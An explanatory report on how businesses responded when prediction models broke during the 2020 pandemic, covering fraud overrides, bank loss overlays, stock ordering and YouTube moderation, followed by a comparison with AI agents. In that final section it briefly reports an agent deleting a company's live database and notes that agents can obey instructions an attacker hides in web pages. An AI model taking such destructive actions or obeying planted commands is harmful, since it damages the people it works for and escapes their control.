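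In theory, waiting a little longer before raising an alarm can eliminate most false alarms. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on wireless communication, cites a classic result for an ideal form of CUSUM. As the alarm threshold h rises, the average time between false alarms grows roughly as e^h or faster, while the delay grows only in proportion to h. Doubling h from 4 to 8 raises e^h from about 55 to about 2,980. With weekly data, this would reduce false alarms from about one a year to one in 57 years, while roughly doubling the delay.

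The ideal form requires knowing the distribution both before and after the change, and in March 2020 nobody knew what the new distribution would be. This form adds the logarithm of how much more probable each observation is under the new distribution than under the old, instead of x − baseline − k. Its h is therefore on a different scale from the 4 percentage points in the sepsis example, and the formula doesn't give that monitor's false alarm rate.

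Experiments show a less favourable trade-off. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to monitor clinical risk models after an artificial change, in a small set of runs on diabetes and sepsis data. The average delay was 1.25 time windows with a threshold of 4 standard deviations, 1.75 with a threshold of 6, and 5.25 with a threshold of 8. The highest threshold eliminated false alarms, but at every threshold the monitor detected the change in only four of six runs. The average delays exclude the missed detections and would be much longer if they counted them.

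The researchers recommend weighing the cost of detecting a change late against the cost of checking false alarms. Suppose a regime change happens once every five years and checking an alarm costs a company $2,000. A sensitive monitor detects a real change in one week but gives a false alarm every 20 weeks. A cautious monitor takes three weeks to detect the change but gives a false alarm only every 200 weeks.

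| Loss per week while the model is wrong | Yearly cost, sensitive monitor | Yearly cost, cautious monitor |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $6,200 | $3,520 |
| $50,000 | $15,200 | $30,520 |

The cautious monitor costs less than the sensitive one unless a faulty model does a lot of damage. A company can therefore justify frequent false alarms for a model that makes expensive decisions, provided that staff keep investigating them.

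### Changes that do no harm

Even a real covariate shift may not need a response, because it can leave a model's decisions about as good as before. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note that common measures of drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance. A fault that removes a whole group of inputs may have little effect, while a short delay in updating one important input may do serious damage.

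An alarm also does not identify the cause. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), by the same team, proposes a sequence of checks. Engineers first find which part of the system the shift came from, then look for a fault within it, such as a failed job or a change in the code. If they find none, they consider whether an outside event could explain the shift and whether that event is over. The paper presents this as a research agenda and does not test it on real incidents.

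The 2026 paper gives an example of why the cause matters. A music streaming service uses its customers' recent activity to predict who will cancel. The activity figures suddenly drop. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them may leave. Or the software may have failed to match some customers with their listening records and entered zeros. Then the customers are as loyal as before, but the model will treat many of them as likely to leave.

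The researchers simulated both situations and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without using new outcomes. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged customers who really leave with the share of leaving customers whom the model flags. One method reweighted old cases to match the new inputs, as in the correction for covariate shift. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when customers' behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the records had failed to match. In the second situation, assuming that performance had not changed gave a smaller error of 0.09. Engineers who misread the cause could therefore estimate their model's performance less accurately than if they had ignored the alarm.

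## How decisions went back to people and simple rules

When staff suspected that a model was unreliable, they had to decide how much of its work to take over. Many left it running but limited its effect. American Express overrode its fraud model for certain types of payment, and banks added their own estimates to the loan losses that their models predicted. The evidence is mixed on whether people then made better decisions than the models. In the most detailed test, buyers at an online grocer kept products in stock less often than the algorithm they overruled would have. YouTube, by contrast, had to reverse almost four times as many video removals after it sent its human reviewers home.

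### From stricter limits to a full pause

The table orders the responses by how much control the model lost. An override is a human decision or rule that replaces a model's output for some cases.

| Response | What the model still did | Example | What it required in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit | Scored every case | JPMorgan Chase's higher minimum credit score | Scores that still ranked cases, and a limit that staff could change |
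| Override for some cases | Decided all the other cases | American Express's rules for certain payments | A way to identify those cases, and software that put the rule ahead of the score |
| Manual adjustment | Supplied a starting figure | Banks' additions to predicted loan losses | People who could estimate the model's error |
| Simpler forecast | Nothing, or ran only for comparison | Yesterday's shipments | Up-to-date records and planners who could work from them |
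| Full pause | Nothing | The University of Michigan's sepsis alerts | Someone with the authority to stop it, and staff who could work without it |

Several banks also set stricter limits, as Instacart had done by raising its thresholds. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, they made their mortgage lending policies more conservative because they lacked valid data for their credit models. JPMorgan Chase began to require a credit score of at least 700 for new and refinanced mortgages, and a down payment of at least 20%.

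The down payment protects the lender even when the credit score is wrong. On a $300,000 house, a buyer who pays 20% down borrows $240,000, and one who pays 5% borrows $285,000. If both default after the price has fallen by 15%, to $255,000, the lender recovers the smaller loan in full but loses $30,000 on the larger one, ignoring selling costs. The minimum score gives no such protection, and it becomes less strict when scores rise for reasons unrelated to risk, as many did during forbearance.

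Companies that paused their demand models needed another forecast immediately. Some used the previous day's shipments, while others used a moving average of recent days. The previous day's shipments reflect a jump in demand after a day, while a seven-day average takes a week to catch up but is less affected by random variation. Instacart faced the same trade-off when it chose how much data to train on.

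Shipments understate demand once stock runs out, so planners who used either method during a shortage also had to look for other signs of demand, such as unfilled orders.

One consumer goods company had a better fallback in the models it had built for hurricanes, which it began to use once its data team understood more about the pandemic. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that companies prepare a range of such specialised models before they need them.

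### American Express

American Express was about to replace its fraud model when the pandemic began. The new model, Gen X, estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent by running it through a sequence of more than 1,000 decision trees, which test conditions such as whether the customer has visited the shop in the past six months. If the probability is above a threshold, the system declines the payment and the customer receives a text to check whether the purchase was genuine.

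Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* reports that, in normal times, the team corrected the model's mistakes one at a time. In October 2019, for example, it took about an hour of discussion to work out why the system was declining cards at an American music festival. By February 2020, the team thought Gen X was ready and expected to finish the release in March.

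Then lockdowns began in India and the United States, where the teams worked. Customers went from one unfamiliar supermarket to another, bought things online that they had always bought in person, and spent large amounts at once. This set off new fraud alerts. The developers had built Gen X on data from before the lockdowns, so many of its assumptions were out of date. They decided to overhaul it before release.

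Meanwhile, the fraud risk staff wrote manual overrides for types of transaction that the model would probably treat as suspicious. Teams in Gurgaon and Phoenix worked around the clock, one starting its day as the other finished.

Such an override also lets through any fraud of the same type. Suppose again that blocking a fraud saves $100 and declining a genuine payment costs $10. Approving a whole category of flagged payments then saves money only if fewer than one in 11 is fraudulent. Criminals may discover which payments are now approved, so staff have to keep checking the share of fraud in the category after they introduce the override.

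The developers also needed faster feedback, so they added features that let them analyse customers' replies to fraud alerts sooner. Their biggest obstacle was a shortage of computing power. Team members told Tech Brew that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud provider, did not seem to have enough capacity for the sudden worldwide demand. Amazon declined to share usage figures. Testing a single idea took up to a month, and a stage that normally lasted a few weeks ran from about March to September. The team began working at weekends, when servers were easier to get.

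Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders worldwide in mid-November 2020. For two weeks, staff watched for customer complaints, which would have reached them through the telephone service teams. They found no serious problems, and by January 2021 the model covered all 112 million cards. The process had taken nearly a year, when it should have taken about three months.

The partial release limited the damage a bad model could do. If Gen X had wrongly declined a payment on one card in 100, the errors would have affected about 112,000 cards in November, compared with 1.12 million after a full release. But two quiet weeks are better evidence about wrongly declined payments, which customers notice at once, than about missed fraud, which they may take weeks to report. American Express gave no figures for either, so outsiders cannot judge how well the overrides or the new model worked.

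### Banks' additions to predicted losses

Banks have to set money aside for loans that they expect to go bad. Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard that large European banks use, the amount depends on the expected credit loss, which is roughly

probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

Suppose 2,000 restaurants owe a bank €100 million. If the bank's model estimates a 2% probability of default and the bank usually loses 40% of a defaulted loan, the expected loss is €0.8 million. In 2020, managers might have thought 5% more realistic, which would raise the expected loss to €2 million. They could have kept the model's figure and added €1.2 million, an adjustment banks call an overlay. An overlay can also be negative, if managers think the model overestimates losses.

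Overlays made up an average of 27% of what banks charged against their 2020 profits for expected credit losses, according to Mazars' *Covid-19*. The accounting firm examined the annual reports of 26 European banking groups, of which 25 disclosed overlays and 20 gave the amounts. These ranged from 5% to 95% of the charge. On average, the charge was 3.5 times as large as in 2019.

Some banks explained that they were offsetting the effects of government support. Payment holidays had shortened how long loans were overdue, and customers had more cash in their accounts, so the models rated borrowers as safer than the banks believed they were. Others pointed to vulnerable industries such as hotels, or wrote that their models did not respond enough to the economic conditions.

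The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, found that the pandemic had created conditions that the banks' models were not designed for. The EBA (2021) also noted that the effect of overlays on the final figures varied widely between banks. Some overlays may have been too small. According to the EBA's *Main takeaways from the IFRS 9 monitoring report* (2022), the banks whose models had raised the probability of default least did use overlays, but in many cases these changed the expected loss by less than 10%. For the restaurants, that would be less than €80,000, while managers thought an extra €1.2 million was necessary.

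The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, defends overlays in principle. Its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) calls them the best available way to allow for a risk with too little historical data. Forcing such a risk into a statistical model makes the model worse, and ignoring it leads banks to underestimate their losses.

In a review of 51 banks at the end of 2023, the ECB found many overlays poorly designed. A third of the banks lacked a sound process and relied too heavily on subjective judgement. IFRS 9 requires a bank to count losses over a loan's whole life, instead of just the next 12 months, once the loan's risk has risen significantly. Only 49% of the banks let their overlays affect, even in part, which loans they classified as having risen in risk. The others could set aside more money for restaurant loans because of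 higher risk and still classify every one of those loans as if its risk had not changed.

The ECB also found a sign that some banks had used overlays to manage their reported earnings, for instance by setting aside more in a good year to report steadier profits. The overlays' size was related to banks' profits before loss provisions, but the losses that the models calculated were not. If the link were due to riskier lending, which brings in more interest and more defaults, one would expect the modelled losses to be related to profits too.

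Overlays outlasted the pandemic. The table shows their average share of the total allowance for loan losses, as reported in *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), a later study by the same accounting firm, now called Forvis Mazars.

| End of year | Overlays as a share of loan loss allowances |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 14% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 12% |
| 2024 | 10% |
| 2025 | 9% |

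The ECB gives a much higher figure, about a quarter at the end of 2023, and saw no downward trend. Part of the difference arises because the ECB counted only allowances for performing loans, while Forvis Mazars included loans already in default, for which banks set aside large sums. If a bank has €40 million in allowances for performing loans, €60 million for defaulted ones and overlays of €10 million, the share is 25% by the ECB's measure and 10% by Forvis Mazars's. The two studies also covered different banks; Forvis Mazars included British and Swiss ones, for example.

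Overlays have persisted partly because new risks emerged. *Financial reporting of European banks*, an earlier Forvis Mazars article with the same title, mentions the war in Ukraine, the energy crisis and inflation. By the end of 2025, the largest overlays reflected economic uncertainty, particularly over US tariffs, and changes to the models. The 2025 overlays therefore mostly don't date from 2020, but banks still adjust their models by hand. The EBA (2023) described overlays as becoming an integral part of how banks estimate losses.

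### Buyers against algorithms

Loan losses make a poor test of human judgement, because government support prevented many of the defaults that managers feared. Retail gives a quicker answer. Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, studied a distribution centre of a European online grocer, whose software recommended an order for each product:

order = expected demand until delivery + safety stock − stock on hand or on its way

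Safety stock is extra inventory held in case the demand forecast is wrong. The software set it in proportion to the typical size of recent forecast errors. Buyers could not easily change the forecast, but they could change the safety stock if they disagreed with the recommended order. In 2020 they often raised it.

The researchers used records for 28 products to simulate 2020 as if the buyers had left the safety stock alone. Availability, the share of days on which a product did not run out, would have been 10.6% higher, and the study's figures imply a rise from about 84% of days to 93%. The buyers also held more stock on average than the algorithm would have, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the year to September 2019, the differences in availability between the buyers and the algorithms had not been statistically significant overall.

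A small change to the algorithm would have helped further. The existing version probably gave equal weight to the errors of the past 30 days. The researchers also tried exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent errors:

new variance = (1 − β) × old variance + β × (latest error)²

The variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the typical error has been 10 bags and the latest error is 40. Smoothing with β = 0.5 raises the estimate of the typical error to 29 bags, while the 30-day method raises it only to about 12. For a 95% chance of not running out, the safety stock should be about 1.64 times the typical error, or 48 bags with smoothing and 20 with the 30-day method. In the simulation, smoothing gave availability on about 98% of days, 16.2% higher than the buyers achieved.

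The comparison probably overstates the algorithms' advantage, because the researchers had to treat sales as demand. If 50 customers wanted a product and only 30 units were in stock, the simulation counts a stock of 31 as sufficient, although 19 customers would still have gone without. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but nobody can tell from these records how much it affected the results. The study also covered just one site, and it tested only the safety stock, since all the methods used the same demand forecasts.

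From August 2020 to November 2021, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran a trial at Tmall Mart, an online supermarket. The trial needed no simulation because algorithms made the final decisions on real orders. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that human buyers placed larger orders than the algorithms did, but their products still sold out more often.

The researchers' explanation is that large orders take longer to arrive when every retailer is short of stock. In an example from Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, doubling an order might lengthen the delivery time by 30% and cut the share delivered by 20%. A buyer who would have received 100 units after ten days instead receives 160 after 13, and the shelf may be empty for the extra three days. One version of the algorithm accounted for this effect of order size on delivery.

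The algorithms were best at managing slow-moving products, such as toilet brushes. People still had to talk to suppliers, who sometimes shared information the algorithms lacked, and to coordinate orders with promotions and price changes. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, which had an interest in seeing its own system succeed.

### When human judgement helped

Other research found more benefit from human judgement. In a large field experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, which was not about the pandemic, letting people adjust the inputs to a forecast raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with automation alone. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, suggests when such a benefit is likely. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the model selectively when there was little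 historical data or a lot of uncertainty, but they could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. Buyers in spring 2020 had little relevant data and faced great uncertainty, which favoured human judgement, but they were also under heavy pressure to avoid empty shelves.

Forecasts of the pandemic itself allow a more direct comparison between people and models. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) collected more than 3,000 human predictions of weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. Individual people tended to do worse than computational models, but over six months their combined forecast was about as good as the models' combined forecast. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden,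 and preventative measures* that combined human forecasts often outperformed computational models. Some of the researchers worked for the two platforms.

Combining forecasts helps most when people make different mistakes. If n people each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 25 people each have a typical error of 20, the typical error of their average is 4 when their errors are independent, but about 14 when the correlation between them is 0.5. Buyers who all react to the same alarming news are likely to make similar mistakes, so a company would gain less from averaging their views. At the grocer, a buyer who changed the safety stock was usually acting on a single judgement rather than an average.

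In the French electricity forecasts, researchers gave the model the date of the lockdown and let it estimate the effect from the data, which made it much more accurate. At the grocer, people tried to estimate the size of the change themselves and did worse than a formula. These are only two cases, both simulations on past data, but they suggest that people were more useful for recognising that conditions had changed than for calculating by how much.

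### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses machine learning to detect videos that may break its rules and send them to human reviewers. In March 2020, it told users that it would "temporarily" rely more on technology for some of the reviewers' work so that fewer people would have to come to its offices.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains the choice that followed. The company could remove only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, which would leave more harmful ones online, or it could let the software remove videos without review and accept more mistakes. It chose to remove more, and tolerated a particularly high error rate for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

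| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), and the figures for appeals and restored videos come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

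The success rate of appeals doesn't measure the software's error rate, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal and people whose videos broke no rules were probably more likely to appeal. YouTube restored 1.4% of the removed videos, up from 0.7% in the previous quarter, so at least that share of removals was wrong. The true share may have been much higher. YouTube says that its reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. If the software removed even a fraction of such videos in the spring, wrongful removals far outnumbered successful appeals.

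Reviewers decided the appeals, so these figures also depend on their judgement and don't measure how often they were wrong. Still, YouTube had little reason to exaggerate its software's mistakes, and by September 2020 it was bringing more reviewers back in response. According to Tubefilter, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as people, especially on hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

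YouTube also reduced the harm from wrongful removals. It normally gives an account a formal penalty, called a "strike", when it removes a video for breaking the rules. During this period it issued no strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident of a violation. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. If the software removed a video by mistake, the creator could get it back without a penalty, but only after noticing the removal and appealing.

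When its reviewers went home, the company lost a check on individual decisions. It also got fewer new labels for training its software, because those labels come from the reviewers' judgements.

### Too few people when they were needed most

YouTube had about 10,000 reviewers, but the pandemic that changed users' behaviour also kept those reviewers away from work. Plans for people to take over when a model fails usually rely on those people being available. That is reasonable when the problem is one music festival, but much less so when a pandemic disrupts the model and the workforce at once.

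Suppose a team can review 100 cases an hour and normally receives 90. If a fifth of the team is absent and the number of cases rises by half, the team can review 80 of the 135 that arrive each hour, leaving 440 waiting after an eight-hour day. Fraud teams faced this kind of backlog if their models flagged several times as many payments as before.

*New study provides insights into how retailers have responded to COVID-19* (2020) reports that in June 2020 the University of Warwick and Blue Yonder, a supply chain software company, identified people as a vulnerability throughout retailers' supply chains. They recommended investing in flexibility, better information and automation. Blue Yonder sells software for this, but other evidence also points to a shortage of staff time. MIT Sloan Management Review found that entire teams at Kroger's analytics company worked on reports that managers now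 wanted weekly or even daily, instead of monthly or quarterly.

Wang and colleagues think that a lack of time also made the buyers' decisions worse. In their theory, buyers had no time to find out whether the algorithm suited the new conditions, and developers had no time to explain or improve it, so buyers trusted it less. The researchers drew on interviews at the company but have not tested the theory. If they are right, handing more decisions to busy staff may make those decisions worse when they matter most.

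A company can save staff time by automating the decisions its models still handle well. At Tmall Mart, a buyer could be responsible for thousands of products, many of which rarely sold. Algorithms took over the slow-moving ones, which cut the number of products per buyer by 70% and let buyers concentrate on the best sellers, Chicago Booth reports.

### Temporary measures with no agreed end

Few of the accounts from 2020 say what would have to happen before a model returned to its old role. American Express had a natural endpoint for its overrides, because its new model was meant to make them unnecessary. YouTube called its change temporary, but Tubefilter was still asking for a timetable when YouTube began to bring reviewers back in September.

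In November 2021, the EBA asked how many overlays banks would keep, and for how long. More than two years later, the ECB found that 44% of banks had not described a clear division of tasks for managing overlays, including rules for escalating problems. Forvis Mazars reports that people who use banks' financial statements want banks to disclose the amount of each overlay, the reason for it and the plan for removing it. The board that sets the accounting standards made the issue a medium-priority project with no deadline.

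An end condition can be simple if outcomes will eventually show who was right. In the restaurant example, the model predicts that 40 of the 2,000 restaurants will default within a year, and the managers predict 100. Allowing for chance, and assuming that restaurants default independently, the number should fall between about 28 and 52 if the model is right and between about 81 and 119 if the managers are. The bank could decide in advance to remove the overlay if fewer than 60 restaurants default in the first year after payment holidays end. This works only if the bank has enough loans. With 50 restaurants, the model would predict 1 default and the managers 2.5, which are too close to tell apart. The bank must also make the comparison, and the EBA found in 2023 that banks differed widely in how far they checked their loss estimates, including overlays, against later outcomes.

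DoorDash's later system for delivery times continuously reports any manual addition that makes the estimates less accurate. It has new outcomes within the hour. A bank that adds an overlay for a trade war or a new climate risk may have no relevant defaults to count for years, but it can still set an expiry date for the overlay, which then lapses unless someone justifies it again.

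## What carries over from prediction models to AI agents

The people who took over from models in 2020 could use information that the models had no input for, such as news of a lockdown. An AI agent can read that news itself, so it might cope better when conditions change. Experiments from 2026 partly support this idea. Agents lost much of their accuracy when a hidden rule changed, and in over a third of cases their description of the rule stayed exactly the same. But adding an agent to a standard ordering formula raised profits when demand for a product shifted. An agent's mistakes can also do more harm than a model's, because an agent can take many kinds of action. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds.

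### A 2020 model and an agent compared

| | Prediction model of 2020 | AI agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A fixed list of numbers and categories | Text, files, web pages and the output of other programs |
| Range of actions | Usually one, such as ordering a case or declining a payment | Anything its tools and passwords allow |
| Speed | A fraction of a second for each separate decision | Seconds per action, with each action building on earlier ones |
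| Feedback | One outcome per decision, after minutes to years | Immediate error messages, but often no early sign of whether the whole task went well |
| Noticing something odd | Only with a separate monitor | Can investigate an oddity, but may overlook it |

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent's errors can compound over many steps and persist unnoticed between human checks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single wrong one spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of these tasks. If an unfamiliar environment lowers that rate to 95%, it completes only 8%. With the same drop, the flour model would make just four more mistakes per 100 decisions. Agents can sometimes correct a wrong step, so the real damage would usually be smaller.

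Fast feedback catches only some of an agent's mistakes. A badly written command often returns an error within seconds, but a command that runs without an error can still be the wrong one. If the agent for the baking aisle mistakenly emails a cancellation of the flour order, the email program will confirm only that the message was sent.

### What agents share with older models

Like the models of 2020, language models learn from past data, in their case text from before a cut-off date. That text covers earlier wars, shortages and the pandemic itself, so fewer events are completely new to an agent than to a model fitted to two years of flour sales. Still, an agent can't predict from an account of panic buying in 2020 alone how many bags of flour a shop will sell next week.

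An agent's actions also change the data it sees later. An agent that orders too little flour can start the same spiral of low sales and small orders that a formula can. Agents can mislead themselves with their own notes, too. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) let a stock-ordering agent write short memos, for example that demand had shifted from about 100 to about 200, and gave it the memos before its next order. If the shift was only random variation, such a memo could distort every order until the agent removed it. But a manager can read and correct a memo more easily than the coefficients of a 2020 model.

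The programs that an agent uses also change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds of change that can break an agent's stored procedures, including moved web addresses, new login methods and altered data formats. Many changes leave a procedure working, so its benchmark also tests for false alarms. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of such procedures, current systems mostly have no way to detect these changes before something fails.

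*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, after harmless interface changes such as renamed fields and additional tools. The model made 71.7% of its requests to other programs correctly in one set of tasks and 58.0% in another. An automatic repair step raised these figures to 81.3% and 80.5%. The changes caused 67 failures on requests the model had previously got right, and an automatic check could detect all but two.

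This kind of change is therefore easier to catch than the concept drift of 2020, which produced scores that looked normal. A change in what a request means would be harder to catch. Suppose a supplier's ordering program starts counting in cases of 20 instead of single bags. If an agent needs 40 bags and requests 40, the request will be valid, but the supplier will send 800 bags.

Many businesses also rely on the same few language models. Suppose 1,000 shops use separate models, and each model independently makes a serious ordering error on 2% of days. On most days, between 11 and 29 shops are affected. If the shops all share a model that fails everywhere at once, they have no errors on 98% of days and 1,000 on the rest. A wholesaler can handle 20 bad orders much more easily than 1,000.

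Separately built models also failed together in 2020, because the pandemic changed the behavior of everyone's customers in the same weeks. Agents that share a model can fail together even without an outside shock, for instance after the model's developer releases a new version. If shops gave their agents different data and instructions, the agents would probably make less similar mistakes.

### What an agent can do that a model could not

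A forecasting failure during the 2025 US tariffs shows the value of looking beyond a model's usual inputs. GDPNow, a statistical model at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimates US economic growth before the official figures appear. On 28 February 2025, its estimate for the first quarter fell from 2.3% to −1.5%, according to Pendered (2025) in *GDPNow*. Owners had been moving gold into US vaults before tariffs could make the move more expensive. The model counted the gold as imports for consumption, so trade appeared to reduce growth by an unusually large amount.

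Gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January and accounted for 60% of the increase in the goods trade deficit. Patrick Higgins, the economist who developed GDPNow, changed its code during the quarter. The Atlanta Fed had done that only once before, during the pandemic in 2020. From 6 March the bank published one estimate with gold and one without.

Higgins (2025) admits in *The Switch* to having some trouble at first spotting the surge in official data, although the press had reported it. One official measure left out gold bars because it classed them as "finished metal shapes", and the advance trade report combined them with other industrial supplies. There was an earlier clue in Swiss figures, which showed gold exports to the United States reaching $17.2 billion in January, up from less than $400 million a year before.

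Higgins calculated that if gold imports stayed at their January and February average through March, they would be $22.2 billion a month above the previous quarter's average, or about $266 billion at an annual rate. Removing that amount would raise the growth estimate by 3.6 percentage points. The difference between the model's versions with and without gold was a little more than half as large, partly because the model's forecast for gold imports in March was lower. In late April, the version without gold showed a slight contraction, as did the first official estimate.

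An agent with web access could have found the press reports and the Swiss figures, reasoned that gold moving between vaults is not consumption, and asked Higgins whether to exclude it. It could have done this without an earlier gold rush in its training data, which is a good reason to expect agents to avoid some of the failures of 2020.

However, an agent can have access to the right information without looking for it or seeing why it matters, and being able to ask questions helps only if it recognises when to ask. Reading widely is also risky. Syed and colleagues explain that language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, so an agent may follow a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A company can restrict what its agent reads, but the agent then loses some of its advantage over a prediction model.

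Repairs by people can be incomplete too. Cetina argues in *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?* that exports of gold and other precious metals in October 2025 distorted the model in the opposite direction, and that the earlier correction may have been too narrow.

### When a hidden rule changes

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) tested whether agents notice an unannounced change. In each of 256 episodes, the agent handled a series of cases from a field such as finance or healthcare. For each case, it saw several measurements and chose one of four actions, ranging from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determined the best action. Before each batch of cases, the agent could try as many invented cases as it liked and see how well each action would have worked.

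The rule changed partway through. One measurement stopped mattering and another took its place. A third reversed its effect, so a high value now required a weaker action instead of a stronger one. The agent could detect this change, known as concept drift, only from worse results or further trials.

The table shows the six models that performed clearly above chance before the change. Accuracy is scaled so that random choices would score 0 and perfect choices would score 100. The last column shows how well the agent identified what had changed, also out of 100.

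| Model | Accuracy | Trials per episode | Earlier trials repeated after the change | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 88 | 10.3 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 99 | 7.0 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53 | 113 | 16.0 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 42 | 5.5 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 23 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21 | 13 | 0.1 | 10 |

These models lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier levels. In 36.3% of the episodes the researchers could compare, agents gave the same account of the rule before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the share was 65.6%. That model almost never repeated an earlier trial, the most direct way to check whether an old result still held.

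Agents found the reversed effect harder to recognise than the replaced measurement. They identified only the replacement in 17.7% of episodes and only the reversal in 4.1%. Lenders in 2020 had a similar difficulty with "current" loans, because a familiar entry in a credit record had taken on a new meaning.

Requiring a minimum number of trials raised the average from 34 to 54 per episode, but accuracy fell by 2 points. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points when agents could still see the earlier cases and their own choices, which the standard test hid. Agents therefore seem to have learned better from evidence they could see than from trials they had to design. A business could give its agent such a record, so the standard test may be harder than normal use.

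The change in the rule explains only part of the low scores, since accuracy averaged 6.2 points higher in a version without the change. The study also left out Anthropic's models and OpenAI's strongest, so the best agents of late 2026 may do better. Most importantly, the agents had no news to read. The experiment shows how they handled a change visible only in the data, as on the first evening of the flour rush, but not how they would have responded to a headline about a lockdown.

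### Ordering stock when demand shifts

Baek and colleagues gave agents some of that context, such as product descriptions and dates. They compared an agent with a standard ordering formula in 1,320 simulated cases, 600 of which used sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. They also tried two combinations. In one, the formula recommended an order and the agent made the final decision. In the other, the agent estimated demand and delivery times and the formula calculated the order.

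The table shows the results for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. A score of 1 would mean selling to every customer without ever having stock left over.

| Situation | Formula alone | Agent alone | Formula advises, agent orders | Agent estimates, formula orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable demand | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Sudden rise | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Sudden fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
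| Upward trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
| Irregular deliveries, a quarter of orders lost | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.218 |
| All cases | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.501 |

The agent was most useful when orders went missing. The formula assumed that every order would arrive on time, so it didn't replace lost ones. The agent could infer that an order was lost and place another. But when demand was stable, the agent sometimes mistook random variation for a real shift and did worse than the formula.

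The agent also took little account of costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost the same as holding an unsold item, and in 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much. With the formula, that share rose from 47% to 60%.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about a crisis like 2020. The formula gave equal weight to all past demand, which makes it a weak baseline after a shift. A method that favours recent data, like the one Instacart adopted, might have closed part of the gap. The agent also had data on how much customers wanted even when the shelf was empty, so it never had to deal with the missing demand data that misled retailers in 2020.

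In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people who saw the agent's recommendation and placed the final order improved on its decisions, scoring 0.534 compared with 0.482 for the agent and formula alone. Participants who could only give the agent general guidance every four periods scored 0.464. The buyers at the online grocer in 2020 had done worse than their software, but they were working under pressure, while the students managed one product at a time.

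### The 2026 war on Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 let researchers test language models on events outside their training data. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments from the first days of the conflict and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could later check. For each moment, they gave the models only news that was already public at that point.

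The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics, where several governments were sending ambiguous signals. At first the models expected a quick end to the fighting, but as more news arrived they moved towards predicting a long war of attrition. They could revise a mistaken view from news reports without retraining, which no demand model of 2020 could do. But the researchers chose the news for them, and the models had no decisions to carry out. EvolveCast, an earlier study which Li and colleagues cite, found that models typically revised their forecasts too little when they received new evidence.

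*Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models for Rapid, Multi-scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more practical use. After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the oil the world consumes, a language model wrote scenarios for the crisis and turned them into inputs for several economic models. Analysts helped choose the numbers and verified them before the calculations. The system did not place orders or move money.

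Businesses again adjusted older models by hand. The Dutch bank ING added a €94 million overlay for losses linked to the war, according to S&P Global. Deloitte's *IFRS 9* reports that British banks took different approaches, but that their average allowance for loan losses as a share of lending barely changed in the first quarter.

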